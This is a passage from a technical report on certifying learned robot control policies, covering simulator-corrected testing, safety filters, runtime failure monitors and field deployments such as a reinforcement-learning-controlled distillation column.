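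Wilcox and colleagues compare their simulation results with the RoboArena ranking, which comes from blinded trials on real robots. On one-armed tasks, four methods appear in both, and the order is the same except that two neighboring methods are swapped. A random order would match at least this closely one time in six. On two-armed tasks, the order of five methods is the same in both. However, RoboArena's robots have only one arm, and two of the five methods are less than a point apart in simulation.

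The agreement is between training methods, not between individual trained policies. RoboArena tested policies trained on real data, and Wilcox and colleagues retrained the same designs on simulated data. When they ran three of the real-trained policies in the simulator unchanged, none completed more than 1.8% of the intermediate steps, which was too little to rank them. This matters to an owner, who has one particular policy to install, because a policy that works well on real robots can look useless in a simulator whose images or physics differ from those it was trained on.

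### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

Instead of asking whether a simulator is accurate enough, a tester can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim:

1. Draw a large number of cases at random from the conditions of interest. A case might be an object and its starting position.
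2. Run the policy on every case in simulation and score each run from 0 to 1.
3. Choose some of the cases at random and run them on the real robot as well.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
5. Add this average to the average of all the simulated scores.

In one experiment, researchers took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. They ran 60 cases both in reality and in simulation, and another 700 in simulation only. In the 60 paired cases, the scores, which gave credit for partial success, averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Adding this difference to the average over all 760 simulated cases, about 0.175, gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

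The correction works because the simulator's error appears twice with opposite signs. If the simulated scores are too low by 0.058 on average, the paired differences add 0.058 back. A bad simulator therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

To get a confidence interval, the researchers test every candidate value for the true average by placing a series of imaginary bets against it, starting with a wealth of 1. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair or worse, and the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. They discard a candidate if the wealth reaches 10, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. The interval is valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known limits. A related technique, control variates, sometimes gave narrower intervals in tests on artificial data, but those intervals missed the true value more often than their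 stated confidence allows.

### What agreement between simulator and robot saves

The number of real trials this saves depends on how much the paired differences vary. If simulated and real scores rise and fall together, the differences are nearly constant, and a few pairs are enough to estimate the error.

| Policy and test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
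|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The number of trials needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the variance. Unlimited simulation would therefore reduce the number of trials by at most about 48% in the first row (1 − 0.054/0.104) and about 35% in the second. The actual reductions were smaller, partly because an interval that is valid for small samples must allow for the wider range that differences can take.

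If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of their differences is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real scores, so simulation helps only when r exceeds 0.5. It can reduce the variance by at most 40% when r is 0.7 and 80% when r is 0.9.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. There, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had an average score of 0.98, and the simulator could not predict its few poor results. Dangerous failures are rarer still. Suppose engineers repeat all 3,000 of the pallet vehicle's missions at A in simulation, and no dangerous failure occurs there either. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of failures that the simulator misses. Millions of extra simulated missions can show that the simulated rate is close to zero, but only paired missions give statistical evidence about the missed-failure rate.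 With 3,000 pairs and no miss, that rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so simulation has not lowered the original bound. Lowering it this way would take as many real missions as testing without a simulator.

The correction also has to come from the same conditions as the estimate. Badithela and colleagues had to assume this even for household objects, because they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while most of their simulated objects came from a digital library. The assumption is harder to defend for a move to another warehouse. If the simulator overstates grip on wet concrete and nearly all the pairs come from dry floors at A, the measured error will be close to zero and the estimate for B will stay too optimistic. The owner needs pairs from B, or at least from the wetted aisle at A.

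### Betting on the next trial

Mahboob and colleagues instead base their estimate on a weighted average of real results, using simulators only to set the weights. Before each real trial, a set of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. The method places an imaginary bet on that prediction, and the size of the bet becomes the trial's weight. The bet is larger when the predicted gap from the average is large and the uncertainty is small. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets.

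The method beats an ordinary average only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. Growing wealth from the bets suggests that the predictions contain information, because if they had no advantage, the chance of the wealth ending at 20 or more would be at most 5%. But as the researchers point out, high wealth does not prove that the estimate is better than an ordinary average.

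The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that moved a bucket about 10 centimetres, using 119 real trials to establish its typical placement error. With 30 trials at a time, most of the simulator collections gave a more accurate estimate than the ordinary average. One collection, which they had deliberately skewed, did not help. These "simulators" were simple probability distributions that contained no physics of the arm.

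It isn't obvious where the improvement comes from, because if the trials are independent and equally variable, the best unbiased estimate is the ordinary average, which weights them equally. The improvement probably comes from the bets shrinking whenever the running average approaches the simulators' prediction, which tends to keep the estimate near that prediction. This makes the estimate more accurate if the prediction is good and less accurate if it is bad. For a certificate, SureSim's interval seems more useful, because its stated confidence does not depend on the quality of the simulator.

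### Simulators that generate video

Building a physics simulator of a warehouse takes a lot of work. A learned video simulator avoids most of that work by predicting the next camera images from the current images and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the predicted images with new commands, and the cycle repeats, so errors in the images can build up just as a policy's errors do.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained such a simulator on 381 hours of a real robot clearing a table. The simulator can also infer the commands from the images. If the inferred commands differ too much from those the policy gave, the run stops, because the video no longer shows what the robot was told to do. Without this check, the correlation between simulated and real results fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

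The researchers compared simulated and real success rates for seven versions of π0.5, with 36 or 37 starting arrangements each. The correlation was 0.984 for four versions on the familiar task and 0.870 for three versions on a new task, which swapped the destinations of utensils and trash. Each version contributes three points to the correlation: following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it. Following instructions was much easier than placing. On the familiar task, real success rates averaged 81% for following instructions and 20% for placing. A simulator that gave every version the same average score on each measure would reach a correlation of 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the new one. The video simulator clearly adds information on the familiar task, but its advantage on the new one rests on only three versions.

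The new task degraded ranking more. The researchers measure ranking error by taking, for each result, the largest real difference that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and averaging these differences. This error rose from 0.022 to 0.171, or from about 2 to 17 percentage points.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compared seven video simulators with real runs of eight tasks, using 324,000 short simulated segments, of which 20 to 30 make up a complete run. The paper reports that following the robot's commands faithfully over a long run matters more than realistic individual frames. Human annotators scored each complete simulated run from 0 to 3, based on whether its outcome matched the real one and how believable the video was. The scale treats a false success and a false failure alike, but the difference is important for a safety decision, because a false success can hide a danger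 while a false failure wastes time.

Many engineers would expect generated video to overrate policies. A simulator that has mostly seen successful grasps might show an object rising with the gripper when the real fingers would have missed it. Developers can reduce this risk by including failures in the simulator's training data, as Ma and colleagues did. The correlations in *SC3-Eval* do not show whether this bias remains, because adding ten points to every simulated success rate would leave them unchanged. The physics simulators of X Square Robot and of Badithela and colleagues tended to underrate policies in their checks against real robots.

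Speed is another limitation. Tseng and colleagues' simulator takes 2.3 seconds on a powerful processor to generate images for 1.6 seconds of robot time. It can run on many processors at once, but a test with millions of missions would still be very expensive.

### A correct ranking with the wrong rate

Suppose three versions of the vehicle's policy fail dangerously in 1, 2 and 4 missions per thousand, and a simulator gives rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every simulated rate is ten times too low. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to pick the best version, but a certifier who relies on the simulated rate accepts ten times the stated risk. Correlation can't measure absolute calibration, because multiplying all the simulated rates by ten or adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged. Tseng and colleagues are therefore wrong to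 describe it as such a measure. The average gap between simulated and real rates would be a better one.

A simulated rate is believable only if engineers have checked the simulator on the physics that causes the failures. X Square Robot replayed recorded commands in its simulator and adjusted two control settings until the simulated arms followed the real ones to within millimetres. The policy still failed every simulated attempt with the glasses. The company acknowledges in its report that settings which reproduce an arm's path may not be best for tasks that depend on contact.

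For the pallet vehicle, the most important contact is between tire and wet concrete. The owner could load the vehicle with sandbags, close B's ramp to people and measure the stopping distance in a few dozen emergency stops. If the simulator predicts 58 centimetres and the vehicle needs 75, the simulated missions on that ramp are too optimistic, and running more of them won't correct the error. A failure map can show where to make these measurements. The most informative stops are those that the simulated vehicle only just completes in time, because they would become collisions if the real grip were slightly lower than the simulated grip.

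## Proofs, safety filters and monitors

Data from a few dozen emergency stops can correct a simulator for one ramp and one load. A mathematical proof can cover every load, speed and slope within stated limits, including untested combinations. But the proof is about a model of the machine, so it applies at warehouse B only if the model is accurate there.

### Proofs about a controller and its machine

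Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as every position within 10 centimetres of the path at any speed up to 1.5 metres per second. It computes every state the machine could reach from there under any permitted disturbance. If none of those states is harmful, the controller is safe for the entire starting set. When the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to find limits on the commands the network could give for any state in the set, compute the set of states the machine could reach one time step later, and repeat from that new set.

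The limits tend to be too wide. Suppose a vehicle is between 40 and 60 centimetres off its path, and the controller corrects half the error at each step. After one step, the true error is between 20 and 30 centimetres. A verifier that treats the position and the correction separately subtracts a correction of 20 to 30 centimetres from an error of 40 to 60, which gives a new error between 10 and 40. This range is 30 centimetres wide, up from 20, although the real error halved, and after many steps it may include collisions that could never happen. Better methods track how the correction depends on the position, but they need more computation. How well such methods work often depends on the network's design, the machine model and the complexity of the set, according to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo,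 2026).

System size is a harder limit. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, explain that the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables in the machine's state. A cart that balances a pole has four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A grid with 100 points per variable then has 100 million points. Six variables need a trillion points, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each, and a small drone with twelve variables needs 10²⁴ points. Splitting the system into parts or refining the grid only where necessary can help. But even a small greyscale camera image has 307,200 pixels, so a proof about a policy that steers from images also needs a simplified model of the image the camera produces from each position.

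A designer can avoid the grid by finding a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A machine that starts where the function is below a given level then stays in that region and returns to its target. Suppose a position error e would grow by 20% per step without control, and the controller subtracts 30% of it. The next error is 1.2e − 0.3e = 0.9e, so the function V = e² falls by 19% per step. If a worn motor delivers only half of each correction, the next error is 1.2e − 0.15e = 1.05e. V then grows by about 10% per step and the machine runs away, because the proof assumed that the motor delivers the full correction.

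Curcio and colleagues saw a certified controller fail on a real drone. They derived a linear controller and its Lyapunov certificate from a simplified model that left out wind and all nonlinear effects. In the manufacturer's simulator, this controller followed a course about as well as two neural policies. On the real drone it was slower than both, and when the researchers switched on a powerful fan, it was the only one of the three to fail. They mainly blame the mismatch between the model and the drone. A neural controller with a proof based on the same model would have the same weakness.

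### Operating regions verified by sampling

The neural policies in that experiment came from a method that Curcio and colleagues published in August 2026. The method provides a statistical statement about a larger region instead of certainty about every state.

1. Start with the region of starting states that the Lyapunov certificate covers.
2. Train a neural policy on scenarios from the region, each of which combines a starting state with a series of disturbances. Training tries small random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that score better.
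3. Test the policy on new random scenarios. If any run breaks a safety limit or falls below the promised performance, add it to the training scenarios, retrain and begin the test again.
4. When a policy passes without a counterexample, enlarge the region along one of its axes and return to step 2. If no policy passes in the larger region, go back to the last one that did and stop growing along that axis.

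The result is a policy, a region and a certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, a random scenario from the region leads to a violation with probability at most ε. The researchers set both ε and δ to 1%. By the zero-failure formula, that requires 459 consecutive scenarios without a violation.

Repeated attempts weaken such a certificate unless the designer corrects for them, just as restarting the count after each failure weakens an ordinary test. If 50 successive policies each had a violation rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 39%. Correcting for this takes little extra work in simulation, because dividing δ by 50 raises the number of clean scenarios needed per test only from 459 to 848.

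The verified region was 6.14 times as large as the Lyapunov region for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the drone. Both regions became about 57% longer per axis on average, but the drone's region has twelve dimensions and the cart-pole's has four, so its total size grew much more. Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning failed the same verification. In the enlarged regions, they broke safety limits in 7% to 20% of cart-pole scenarios and 15% to 54% of drone scenarios, even though their average scores had levelled off during training.

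The 1% is an average over starting states drawn evenly from the region. A policy could meet it and still fail every time it starts in one corner that makes up 1% of the region's volume, and a machine that usually starts in that corner would usually fail. This is the condition-mix problem again, except that here the designer has chosen and recorded the mix.

The hardware tests measured how quickly and accurately the machines moved, and did not count violations. On the cart-pole, the researchers placed the cart 10, 20 or 28 centimetres from its target and ran it for 20 seconds. A policy trained with random noise in its sensor readings and commands settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, with or without the fan. One trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds without the fan. Both had passed verification with no violations and had nearly the same guaranteed performance in simulation, so this difference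 could not be predicted from the certificate. On the drone, the policy trained with noise also flew most smoothly and had the lowest average tracking error. Checking the certified 1% limit on violations on the real drone would take another 459 flights without a violation.

Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for the real machine. Their evidence is that policies from the first stage of training, which had small regions, mostly did badly. On the drone task, neither of these policies finished the course in the manufacturer's simulator. Policies from the final stage had larger regions but also much more training, so the comparison can't show whether region size or the extra training mattered.

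This approach is attractive for the pallet vehicle because the region could be defined by physical quantities instead of a place. If a certificate covered grip above 0.25, slopes up to 10% and loads up to a tonne, the owner could check whether conditions at site B fall within those limits. The certificate would still depend on the simulator's model of a tire on wet concrete.

### Safety filters and a braking example

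A safety filter checks a learned policy's commands rather than proving the policy itself safe. It lets the policy act while the machine is inside a safe set of states, and changes or replaces commands that would take it outside. Every state in the set must have an available series of commands that keeps the machine in the set from then on. A state can therefore be outside the set even if no collision has happened yet. For example, a vehicle moving at high speed one metre from a wall may be unable to avoid hitting it.

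Engineers often describe the set with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. At every state in the set, there must be a command for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as 2h. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. At each time step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that meets this condition.

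Hess and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The learned policy never brakes. An emergency stop takes v²/(2 × 5), or 3.6 metres, so the barrier function is the distance left over after such a stop:

h = distance to the obstacle − v²/10

At 6 metres per second, a simple filter waits until h is zero, 3.6 metres from the obstacle, then brakes fully and stops just in time. The barrier filter, with α(h) = 2h, requires braking of at least 5 × (1 − 2h/v). At the same speed, the required braking becomes positive when h drops below 3 metres, 6.6 metres from the obstacle, so the barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently.

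The proof assumes that the machine can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a level floor, this requires a grip (coefficient of friction) of at least 0.51, because the deceleration can't exceed the grip times gravitational acceleration. The table shows how the simple filter performs when the floor has less grip but the filter still assumes the same braking rate.

| Grip | Strongest braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
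|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5.0 | 3.6 m | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 m | 3.8 m/s |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 m | 4.7 m/s |

The barrier filter also fails. With a grip of 0.3, it begins to brake 6.6 metres from the obstacle, which is far enough away to stop. But it brakes lightly at first because it relies on braking harder later, and the machine hits the obstacle at about 2.1 metres per second. The pallet vehicle could also hit an obstacle. A filter set for the dry, level floor at A would start braking 19 centimetres away, but the vehicle needs 58 centimetres to stop on B's wet ramp. It would slow only from 1.5 to 1.2 metres per second before the collision.

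A robust filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits, such as any grip down to 0.2. Its proof also holds at B if the grip of the floors there never falls below 0.2. The owner then has to find out how slippery B's floors get, which is much easier than finding out how often a learned policy fails there, although a single oil spill could still push grip below that limit.

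Finding a good safe set is difficult for complicated machines. One common technique requires polynomial equations of motion, and sets designed by hand tend to be smaller than necessary. Predictive filters avoid much of the problem by searching, at each time step, for a series of commands that would bring the machine to a known safe condition within a fixed time. In the braking example, Hess and colleagues use standstill as that condition and look ahead 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this covers speeds up to 7.5 metres per second. The search has to finish before the next command is due, and this is hard to guarantee for nonlinear machines.

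Some researchers build filters without a model of the machine. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, built one for robot arms that work from camera images. Its safe set contains the arm positions where the camera can see the goal and the view is familiar to the policy's own vision network. On a real arm, the filter raised one policy's success rate from around 60% to around 86%. The paper's "execution guarantee" means that the policy reaches its best attainable success rate, which can be well below 100%. The guarantee also assumes that nothing blocks the view of the goal except things that already blocked it in the demonstrations. A new stack of pallets at B could break that assumption.

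### Safety margins when the policy changes

A designer who doesn't know the model's error can estimate it from test runs. A robust barrier filter then adds a margin r for that error:

predicted rate of change of h ≥ −γh + r × ‖∇h‖

Here γ is a positive constant, and ‖∇h‖ measures how strongly h responds to a change of state. Conformal prediction is a simple way to choose r. The designer runs the machine 200 times, records the largest model error in each run and sets r to the 181st smallest. If the next run comes from the same source as the first 200, its error has at least a 90% chance of staying within r.

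Changing r changes the filter's commands, so the machine visits different states, where the model may be less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (June 2026) gives an example in which a margin calibrated this way makes a safe machine unsafe. The model in the example has the direction of a command's effect backwards. During calibration, a constant command happens to move the machine away from danger, so every run is safe, but the measured model error is large. This error produces a large margin, which makes the filter issue strong commands in the direction that is safe according to the model. These commands drive the real machine out of the safe set with probability 1.

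The paper's remedy is to change the margin in steps. Each new margin is the error measured under the old filter plus an allowance for how much changing the filter could increase that error. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was to cover the model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8% of runs, one recalibrated without the allowance in 87.2%, and the new method in 99.8%. The robot avoided collisions with all three, so the experiment shows that the new method met the coverage target but not that it improved safety.

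The calculated allowance grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it could be too large to be useful for a six-minute mission. It also covers only changes in the policy, so runs at site A can't be used to calculate the margin needed for a slicker floor at site B.

### What runtime monitors measure

A barrier filter needs measurements such as distance and speed. For a policy that works from images, engineers may instead use a runtime monitor, which checks for unfamiliar conditions or impending failure and triggers a stop or a fallback. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent behavior and lack of progress on the task. Other monitors examine the policy's inputs or internal state.

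Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two signals in a monitor called FIPER. To measure novelty, they train a small network to imitate a fixed, random network on observations from successful runs. The two networks disagree more on unfamiliar observations. To measure uncertainty, they have the policy generate many candidate movements for the same observation and calculate how scattered these are. They use entropy instead of variance because movements that pass an obstacle on different sides can be far apart even when there is little uncertainty about either route. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

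Designers set the thresholds using only successful runs, because collecting real failures would be dangerous. In one version, the designer takes the highest score from each successful run and sets a threshold that at most, say, 10% of new successful runs should exceed. FIPER's real-robot tasks used ten runs, too few for the standard conformal formula to support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11. The method does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

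Römer and colleagues tested three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope and pushing a chair). In some runs they changed object sizes, starting positions or targets. The table gives averages over all five tasks.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm, as share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
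| Both signals, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The paper's main results use the rule in the top row, which the false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The researchers set the guaranteed threshold for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but it produced false alarms in 16% of successful runs. A likely reason is that many test runs took place under changed conditions, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Changed conditions can therefore make the monitor less reliable, as they can the policy.

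### Missed failures, false alarms and warning time

The monitor in *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) measures how far a VLA model's internal state is from its average during successful demonstrations. On 240 runs of a real robot arm, half of them failures, the monitor's AUC was 0.912. This is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, and guessing would give 0.5. In another test, the arm worked at the edge of its reach, where the policy alone triggered the robot's built-in protective stop in all 20 trials. The monitor halted the arm before that stop in 16 of 20. With four misses in so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 40% at 95% confidence.

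In simulation, the monitor's AUC on unseen tasks was 0.97 in one set of object-handling tasks but only 0.58 in a set that tested spatial arrangements, although the policy, robot and simulator were the same. An owner therefore can't assume that a monitor validated on one kind of job will work on another. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may miss failures in which the policy's internal state looks normal.

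*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how a failure classifier can score well partly because of factors unrelated to failure. Mahato and Ren covered part of the simulated camera image of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, and its successes fell from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations identified the last moments before a failure with an AUC of 0.972. When they shifted the image instead, its AUC was 0.689. The higher figure is probably too favorable, because the runs for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

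The classifier gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run when its threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from such runs. Some may have been justified, since the model also fails in many undisturbed runs. But a pallet vehicle with that many warnings per mission would stop about 33 times an hour, and its operators would soon want to switch the monitor off. Changing the colors of the image caused no failures in 100 runs, so a detector that reacted to any unfamiliar image would have raised only false alarms in those runs.

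An alarm also has to come early enough. Monitors that add up scores over several steps are less likely to react to a single odd image, but they take longer to raise an alarm. At ten steps a second, a five-step window takes half a second to fill. The pallet vehicle travels 75 centimetres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance on the wet ramp. FIPER's average alarm time of 30% of the maximum run length doesn't show how much time remained before each failure.

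### From miss rate to dangerous-failure rate

Hess and colleagues express risk as a product of four factors: how often hazardous behavior occurs, how often it leads to a critical event, how often nobody and nothing can bring that event under control, and how often severe harm follows. A monitor acts on the third factor. Let λ be the rate at which the policy would fail dangerously without a monitor, m the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and s the share of alarms after which the stop fails or comes too late. Then

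dangerous failures per hour = λ × [m + (1 − m)s]

The pallet vehicle's 3,000 clean missions put λ at no more than 0.01 per hour. If the monitor misses 9% of dangerous failures, as FIPER did with task failures at its most sensitive setting, and 1% of stops come too late, the bound falls to about 0.001 per hour, which is still about 1,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

To meet that limit, the monitor and the stop together could let through only about one dangerous failure in 10,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous failures, all caught and stopped in time. Nobody can stage that many on a real vehicle, but it is feasible in a simulator, provided the simulated failures give the monitor inputs that resemble those from real ones.

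The formula is correct only if m is the monitor's miss rate in missions where the policy fails. Suppose the monitor cannot detect failures in 1% of missions, and the policy fails dangerously in 1 mission in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, 1 mission in 100,000 has an undetected failure. If a dirty lens causes both, every failure may go undetected, which would make the rate 1 in 1,000.

Common designs make it likely that a policy and the monitor or filter checking it will fail for the same reason. FIPER and the filter by Ahmed and colleagues both reuse the policy's own vision network, and SentryVLA reads the policy's internal state. This saves training data and focuses the check on features that matter to the policy. But if the network encodes a mirrored wall as an open aisle, the policy drives towards it and the monitor classifies it as a familiar aisle. A laser scanner or a wheel-slip sensor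 with its own simple logic would be less likely to make the same mistake.

The miss rate can also change with the site. For example, a monitor might miss 1% of failures that start with an unfamiliar image and all failures caused by a floor that looks dry but is slippery. If slippery floors cause 1% of dangerous failures at site A and half of those at site B, the same monitor misses about 2% of dangerous failures at A and about 50% at B.

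### Certifying the filter instead of the policy

These results favor putting the proof into a small, separate component. A policy with millions of parameters that interprets images is far beyond current proof methods, while the braking filter is a few lines of arithmetic. The filter's proof holds for any policy, so updating the policy doesn't invalidate the evidence for the hazards the filter covers. The proof's assumptions are about quantities that people can measure at a new site, such as grip, slope, load and reaction time. Hess and colleagues argue that an ideal filter reduces the chance of an uncontrollable event to zero, and some safety standards already recommend such an arrangement. The researchers add that real sensors and models can only approximate the ideal.

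Perception is the biggest gap. Hess and colleagues assume that the filter knows the machine's exact state and which states are harmful. In their braking example, a sensor that overestimates the distance by half a metre would cause a collision at 2.2 metres per second, even on a dry floor. A 0.2-second delay before braking would, on its own, cause a collision at 3.5 metres per second. Together, the two errors would cause one at 4.1 metres per second. If the sensor misses a person entirely, the filter calculates a safe distance to something else. A simple laser scanner has well-understood errors, but a filter that uses a learned vision model to find people depends on the kind of component it was supposed to make harmless.

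Some processes have no safe stop, such as the chemical reactions Lundteigen describes, which must run to completion. A filter can still work there in principle, because its definition requires only a backup controller that keeps the process in the safe set. But that controller may have to manage the reaction by itself for hours, and somebody has to prove that it can. Stopping can also be dangerous for vehicles. If the coefficient of friction between a pallet and the forks is 0.3, braking harder than about 2.9 m/s² makes the load slide. A filter that brakes at 5 m/s² to protect a pedestrian could make the pallet slide off and hit them, so its safe set has to account for the load.

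Hess and colleagues expect safety filters to reduce testing, but they call how much they reduce it an open question and concede that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the original controller. A filter also does not protect against hazards that its designers left out.

A safety filter can also reduce productivity. Suppose the pallet vehicle often has only 30 centimetres of clear space in front of it. It could then safely travel at 1.1 metres per second on B's wet ramp and at its usual 1.5 on a dry, level floor. If the filter assumed the wet ramp's grip and slope everywhere, the vehicle would take almost 40% longer to cover dry, level stretches with that little clearance. The owner could let the filter use a higher grip value on dry floors, but whatever determines that a floor is dry would then be part of the safety function.

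## Records from plants, factories, mines and vehicle fleets

A learned policy has run inside conventional safety limits at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. This may be the longest public record of its kind, but it comes only from the vendor and the customer.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers could not do both when the weather changed suddenly, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning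 in control of a chemical plant*.

The automation company Yokogawa (2022) and JSR describe in a joint statement how they introduced a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Control Global adds some details.

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy in it.
2. They checked its commands against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings that the policy suggested and typed in the ones they accepted.
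3. The policy then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the column for 840 hours. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The companies themselves make the slightly weaker claim that "basically, no human intervention was required". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Stopping it would have ended the record of no manual takeovers, even if nothing was wrong.

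Direct control resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reported nearly a year of operation without problems. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over that time, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. An ENEOS manager said at Yokogawa's user conference that by 2026 the policy had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report of the talk.

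It isn't clear which version of the policy produced this record. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. But the later customer story says a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, in which case the previous version ran for the 840 hours.

Four years is about 35,000 hours, ignoring shutdowns. Even if one version had run throughout without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its dangerous failure rate would be about 9 in 100,000 per hour, which is within the weakest band, PL a. The plant doesn't rely on the policy for more than that, because the interlocks perform the safety functions. None of these accounts gives how often the policy triggered the interlocks, which would be useful to know. The accounts cover only one column with two valves. The plant's staff would like to try the method on a polymerization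 process next, which would be a first test of whether the success carries over.

### Cooling systems at more than one site

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Researchers from DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane, which supplied the conventional controllers. At each site, the policy operated the chiller plant, which produces cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings within fixed limits. Neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 further limits, such as limits on temperature. The policy discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the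 lowest predicted energy use.

For three months at each site, the policy and the conventional controller ran on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional controller. Some limits turned out to be too tight for either controller, so the team revised them with Trane, which changed the definition of a failure during the trial.

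These results are evidence that the learning method transfers, but they provide little evidence about moving a trained policy, because the networks at each site learned from that site's own data. The networks were also retrained every day, so each version controlled the plant for about a day. Engineers fixed software during the trials and several times changed the program that passes commands to the equipment. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, so a building in a hotter city would probably save less.

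*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's own data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it lacks a public primary source for them. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres, which is some evidence that Google used reinforcement learning there. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's well-known 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

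*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a more recent trial in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours of experiments. Zhan and colleagues also tested the method in a separate testbed, which is weaker evidence that it transfers to new sites than a test at a second commercial site would be. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

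### Learned robots on production lines

More than five million industrial robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026). Most still repeat taught positions, and detailed published counts exist for only a few deployments of learned policies.

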